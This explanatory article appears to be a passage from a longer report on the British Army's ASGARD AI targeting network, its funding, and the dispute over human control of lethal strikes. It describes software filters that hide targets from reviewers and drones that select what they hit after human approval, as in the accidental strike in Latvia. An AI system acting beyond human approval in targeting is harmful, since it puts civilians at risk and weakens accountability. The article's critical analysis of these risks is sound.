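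In November, 4th Light Brigade used two GEREON ground robots from ARX Robotics on Exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya. The company told the UK Defence Journal that the robots identified targets and sent the information into ASGARD, which no uncrewed ground vehicle had done before. One battalion also left a robot to watch a supply route. ARX also claimed that the robots made the Army's Sense-Decide-Effect process ten times faster (West, 2026, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*).

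The company did not specify a baseline. Walker had used the same multiple for the same brigade in June 2025, before it had the robots. If both figures were literally true and measured the same thing, the brigade would be a hundred times faster than in 2024. The brigade commander, Brigadier Tom Robinson, praised the exercise but did not repeat the number. His brigade is due to deploy to NATO's eastern flank in April 2027.

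### Money for the Digital Targeting Web

The wider Digital Targeting Web moved more slowly. Pollard (2025), in *Military Intelligence*, told Parliament in December that the Ministry had set no date for completing it. In January, Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*, said the first version, due in 2026, would digitise "selected targeting processes". This is much less than the web that the Strategic Defence Review planned for 2027.

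British commandos tried an early version in Norway with allied forces. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin told Janes (2026) that the participants passed data to an allied F-35 and linked to a HIMARS rocket launcher. They then sent a damage assessment back to a commando in a trench and to the strategic headquarters in Britain. "We're able to do that in milliseconds," he said. That can only be the time the data took to travel, because reading the assessment and acting on it would have taken longer. Strasdin expected a further improvement towards the end of 2026.

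When POST reviewed the web in May 2026, its funding still depended on the government's overdue Defence Investment Plan. The plan, published on 30 June, allocated an additional £1.8 billion to the web, according to *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026). Funding up to the 2029–30 financial year includes £740 million for connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons, and £420 million for the Digital Backbone (the shared networks, cloud storage and data services the web will run on). The government expects to spend at least £17 billion on the backbone and the web combined between 2030 and 2035.

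None of these sums is for ASGARD alone. The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* promises £1.6 billion of new investment in drones and ASGARD combined. The £180 million ceiling on DDAD suggests that most of that will go on drones. The ministry's *DIP Four Page Summary* sets out more than £20 billion to make the Army ten times more lethal, including spending on missiles and armoured vehicles as well as AI. It also makes recce-strike the Army's way of fighting "at all levels".

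Different ministers now have to carry this out. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that John Healey, who had announced ASGARD, resigned as Defence Secretary. Dan Jarvis succeeded him, and by September 2026 Wes Streeting had replaced Jarvis and Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The group, which campaigns against armed drones, calls the increase in military spending "eye-watering".

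### What stands in the web's way

Much of the difficulty is about who can give orders to whom. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for the web's results, but the National Armaments Director Group, a separate procurement body, delivers the technology. The Army, Navy and Air Force each run their own targeting projects. Sylvia and Thomson, in their October 2025 analysis for RUSI, judged that the Command could coordinate the others but had little power to compel them. The risk for ASGARD is that the Army builds a network that works well for a corps but does not fit with what the other services have built.

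Funding was also badly timed. Sylvia and Thomson wrote that the web's teams would have no dedicated budget until 2027, the year the web was due. Companies had to work under existing contracts or in the hope of being paid later, which favours large firms with cash to spare over the small suppliers the Ministry says it wants.

The web depends on underlying computer systems, including the Digital Backbone, which brings together 11 sets of services. POST reports that the Backbone's delivery plans have fallen behind schedule. The web will also need a secret-level cloud, which by October 2025 appeared to have missed two deadlines. Sylvia and Thomson write that the Ministry does not know what its own digital systems look like. Connecting systems that nobody has fully mapped is hard, and using AI does not remove that work.

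A year later Sylvia was more positive. In RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, he found "strong foundations" and significant technical progress. But he still recommended stronger authority for the web's leaders and clearer funding, so the main complaints of 2025 remained. He also asked the Ministry to address a shortage of digital skills and to publish its technical standards so that companies know what to build to.

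Sylvia wants exercises large enough to test whether the services can share data and whether sharing it changes the outcome of a battle. NATO's next very large exercise is Steadfast Defender 2027, which he and Thomson had already identified as the decisive test of whether the web works.

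## Who decides to strike: the dispute over human control, 2025 to 2026

Public accounts of ASGARD agree that, for now, a person approves its strikes. This is usually called having a human in the loop, meaning the system cannot strike until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the system can strike by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The difference matters most when that person is busy or jamming has cut the link, because only a system with a human on the loop can then carry on.

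Two press reports from July 2025 suggested that the arrangement could change. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes an i Paper report that the system could technically run without human oversight. Insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. Sources told Breaking Defense about a future version that would find and identify targets by itself and choose the weapon. It would then cue attack helicopters, F-35s or drones to strike "upon final confirmation by commanders 'on-the-loop'".

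That last phrase contradicts itself. If the weapon needs a commander's confirmation before it strikes, the commander is in the loop by the usual definition. The sources may have used the wrong term, or they may have meant that a commander would confirm a whole batch of targets and then watch the system work through them, which would be a much bigger change.

Engineers who can make software wait for human approval can usually remove that step, so The i Paper's report is less surprising than it sounds. The Army therefore keeps a person in the loop mainly through its rules for using the software, and those rules depend on government policy.

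### What the government has promised

The Ministry of Defence set out its position in a 2022 policy document, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy did not rule out putting AI into weapons, but it required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, according to the 2026 Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the government said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that no state should develop them.

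The second promise depends on the first. The government defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. If officials decide that very little human involvement is appropriate in some context, a weapon with that little involvement is not "fully autonomous", and the promise does not prevent them from building it. In *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* (2026), Drone Wars UK called the policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

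The wording is loose for a practical reason. Britain already operates Phalanx, an air defence gun that, according to a POST briefing on automation, can identify and respond to incoming threats faster than a human operator. A promise that a person would approve every shot would make the gun too slow to stop a missile. A warship at sea also has few civilians around it. The situation is very different for a corps headquarters looking for an enemy command post in a town, and the public wording does not spell out what human involvement would be appropriate there. Drone Wars UK is right about the vagueness, but "meaningless" is too strong, because the policy excludes weapons for which nobody is responsible.

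It is also unclear how far a rule about weapons covers ASGARD Decide, which sorts information for a headquarters but does not attack anything. Breeze (2023) concentrated on this kind of software in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, a submission to a House of Lords inquiry. Breeze argued that AI could strain the laws of war when it is used for the information and decisions behind a strike, as well as when it automates killing. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians and to keep the expected civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. A program that wrongly labels a building can undermine both judgements before any weapon is involved.

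Other official statements cover AI in general. POST describes British policy on AI-enabled systems as "meaningful human control", including human responsibility and accountability. This sounds firmer than the Ministry's own phrase. The Ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, a Joint Service Publication, promise military advantage from AI "when operated alongside human decision-makers". The British Army (2023) promised to be a "trusted and responsible user of AI". These statements are all based on people staying involved, but none specifies how long an officer should have to consider a target or what the officer should see.

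### The Lords inquiry and the debate in 2026

In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems called for proper democratic oversight of how the government develops and uses such weapons. The government replied that its approach was already cautious throughout, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026).

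That reply did not settle who should do the checking. Even if the Ministry is careful in private, Parliament cannot confirm this without information. The Ministry has declined on security grounds to publish details of how its suppliers' programs fit together in ASGARD Decide. Secrecy about software that an enemy might attack is reasonable, but ministers could still publish the rules for human approval, or show test results to a parliamentary committee in private.

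By 2026, some ministers and officers wanted more freedom. In February, the government began a review of the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems, which it said needed to be "fit for the current era of threat". Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times after a drone industry summit in Latvia that there must be a human in the loop. He said Britain also needed the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one.

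Carns insisted that this was consistent with existing policy, and he was probably right, since the policy requires appropriate human involvement but does not promise a human in the loop. International law experts told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could put heavy pressure on the legal frameworks for responsibility and the protection of civilians. Carns's remarks show that a minister was willing to defend the possibility The i Paper had reported a year earlier, but he was discussing weapons in general, so they are not evidence of a plan for ASGARD.

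The government that took office in the summer continued its predecessor's policy. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI.

International law is unlikely to limit autonomous weapons soon. In 2025 Britain opposed negotiations on a new binding treaty on them, according to Drone Wars UK. However, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists 76 states that supported opening negotiations on the basis of an existing draft. Seventy of them belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the talks take place, and make up a majority of its members.

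The convention works by consensus, however, so one country can block a decision. In November 2026 its members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and both countries weakened the text. Even a strong treaty might not affect ASGARD while a person approves each strike, but it would matter more if the Army moved to a human on the loop.

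### The case for deciding faster

Ian Blair, a technical adviser on ASGARD, gave the military argument in *Soldier*. He said that if an enemy needs five minutes to find and kill British soldiers, the British must be able to find and kill the enemy in four. The Army could not make its people or weapons move much faster, he argued, but it could change the process between them.

This argument is strong for targets that soon move, such as rocket launchers, and much weaker for fixed targets such as bridges. Staff could therefore allow less time for launchers and more for bridges. A single goal for average speed would hide this difference.

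Supporters also expect better decisions. The British Army says ASGARD will make targeting more accurate as well as faster. POST gives a hypothetical example of how the wider Digital Targeting Web might improve accuracy. A radar detects what may be a tank, and the software shows the commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position before the system suggests a weapon. Without the software, staff might not have known the drone was available and might have fired on the radar report alone.

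Automatic messages also prevent some mistakes, such as a tired officer copying a grid reference wrongly. This benefit is plausible, but the Army has published no error rates that would show whether ASGARD delivers it. Software can also spread an error faster. If the first program labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, every later program may receive the same label, and an officer who sees it on three screens may think three separate sources have confirmed it.

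### The case against

Drone Wars UK argues that speed reduces human oversight until people are "merely rubber-stamping the output of the machine". It also considers AI unreliable, especially in towns, where most wars take place and military targets are hard to tell from civilian ones. In its view, finding tanks on open ground during an exercise is a poor guide to how well AI would perform in those conditions.

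Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, sees a real risk that AI will push people further out of military decisions, according to Computer Weekly's summary of her argument. This would reduce accountability and make it easier to resort to violence. The point about accountability applies directly to ASGARD. An officer who approves a strike is responsible for it on paper. But if the mistake lay in a label that a program attached several steps earlier, and the officer had no way to discover it, blaming the officer will not correct the fault, and the supplier and the people who tested the program may escape scrutiny. Her point about resorting to violence is harder to apply to a system meant for defending Estonia, where Russia would have made the first move.

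Critics point to recent American operations. In *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, Drone Wars UK discusses a US strike on a girls' school in Iran. The strike killed at least 165 people, most of them children, according to Computer Weekly. The site had belonged to a naval compound until 2016, and Amnesty International and The New York Times suggested that US forces had relied on old information. Drone Wars UK also quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that staff had matched sites to a library of targets in days, compared with weeks or months for similar work in earlier conflicts. They had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets.

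The strike on the school suggests that an officer with little time may wrongly approve a target by checking that its location matches the target list but not how old the list is. Nobody has confirmed that AI selected the school, so the case does not prove that AI caused the deaths.

Even when a person makes the final decision to strike, software can influence it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. American image-recognition software picked out a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and badly injured a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The software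 influenced the commander's decision by drawing attention to the vehicle, and if the survivor's account is right, that decision was wrong.

### Are more civilian deaths inevitable?

Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". The Ministry did not respond when the magazine asked what it was doing to prevent this.

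The total harm depends on the number of strikes and the average harm each one does. General Walker has said that ASGARD would let a corps strike ten times as many targets in a day. If it did, the average harm per strike would have to fall by 90 per cent to keep the daily total the same. That standard would be hard to meet, which gives some support to Cole's warning.

"Inevitably" is still too strong. Walker's figure is what a corps could strike, and the corps may run out of munitions long before reaching it. Many targets in a war with Russia would be vehicles in fields and forests with no civilians nearby. A precise strike might also replace a heavy artillery barrage, or stop a launcher that was about to hit a town. Cole does not estimate any of these effects, and ASGARD has no published record in war on which to base an estimate.

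Shabibi found no evidence that American targeting AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia after its introduction there in December 2017, and the investigation's title refers to increased harm. The US military has not disclosed which strikes used the software, so changes in civilian harm after that date do not show whether it made strikes safer or more dangerous. A sharp rise in the number of strikes would create a serious risk of more civilian deaths, and the British Army has not published evidence that it can control that risk.

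### How speed puts pressure on the reviewer

Approval can become a formality even if nobody intends it. Suppose a headquarters takes three hours to deal with a target, with 10 minutes spent on human review and 170 on the other steps. Software then cuts the other steps to five minutes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other steps | 170 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Human review | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
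| Total | 180 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Review as a share of the total | 6% | 67% |

The headquarters is now 12 times as fast, and the officer still has the full 10 minutes for the review, which supports the Army's case. But suppose the commander next asks staff to halve the total time, from 15 minutes to seven and a half. The review alone takes 10 minutes, so staff could meet the new target only by shortening it.

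The number of targets adds to the pressure. Walker put a corps's old output at 24 targets a day. Reviewing them at 10 minutes each would take four hours. Reviewing ten times as many would take 40 hours, or five people working eight-hour shifts. One person covering them all in a single shift would have two minutes for each. A headquarters that plans to strike more targets therefore needs more legal advisers and reviewers as well as more munitions.

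### What the reviewer never sees

A second invented example uses the kind of filter the Army has described for ASGARD Decide, which reduces 1,000 images to 20. Suppose 25 of the 1,000 matter. The software passes the analyst 16 of these and four that do not matter.

A careful analyst can catch the four errors but will never see the other nine important images, which are among the 980 that the software rejected. Human approval therefore protects against the software's bad suggestions but not against its omissions.

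Some of the nine might show enemy air defences, and missing them would put British aircraft at risk. The danger to civilians could be just as serious. A filter that looks for military equipment might discard a picture showing a school bus outside the same site, even though the bus would have been a reason not to strike.

Staff can partly check for this by looking at a random sample of the rejected images. If nine of the 980 were important, a sample of 100 would have about a 62 per cent chance of including at least one. That is too unreliable to protect any particular target, but staff could use regular samples to find out whether the filter often misses important images. Under the old method, an exhausted analyst looking through all 1,000 images might have missed more than nine, so a fair judgement of the filter would require testing both methods.

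### What would make approval meaningful

The two examples suggest that the Army should protect the time reviewers need to check a target. If it measured that time separately from the rest of the sensor-to-shooter time, commanders could demand faster software without shortening the review. Reviewers would still get less time for urgent targets, but an officer would have to decide that the urgency was real.

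Officers also need to see the evidence behind a recommendation and know how old it is. ASGARD makes this harder because it saves bandwidth by sending short messages instead of video. An officer who receives only the word "tank" and a set of coordinates can check very little. The headquarters would need the original image and a recent view of the surroundings, at least for targets near civilians. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted attack, describes how faulty sensors and mislabelled data can cause errors in the software that staff rely on.

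The evidence can also go out of date after approval, since civilians may arrive during the Dart 250's long flight. According to Drone Wars UK, the manufacturer says the drone can home in on jamming equipment, and Helsing says its HX-2 can find a target again without a data link. A person may therefore approve one target while the weapon's software selects what it hits. In May 2026 two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility in Latvia by accident. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory was that Russian jamming had confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong site by themselves. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. An approval for weapons like these should cover the area they may search and what they should do if they lose the target.

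Authority to refuse is harder to guarantee than time or data. A junior officer may have the formal right to reject a recommendation but hesitate to use it when the commander wants a result and the software shows high confidence. The refusal rate would give some indication of whether officers exercise that right. If reviewers approved all of several hundred targets, the software might be excellent, or the reviewers might have stopped checking. The Army could test which was true by inserting known errors during exercises and counting how many the reviewers caught.

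All of this depends on records of what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, and what the weapon hit. Without records of what weapons hit, the Army could measure how fast it approved strikes but not how often it was right. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the Ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If that continues, ASGARD's users will have no reliable way to learn from mistakes that harm civilians.
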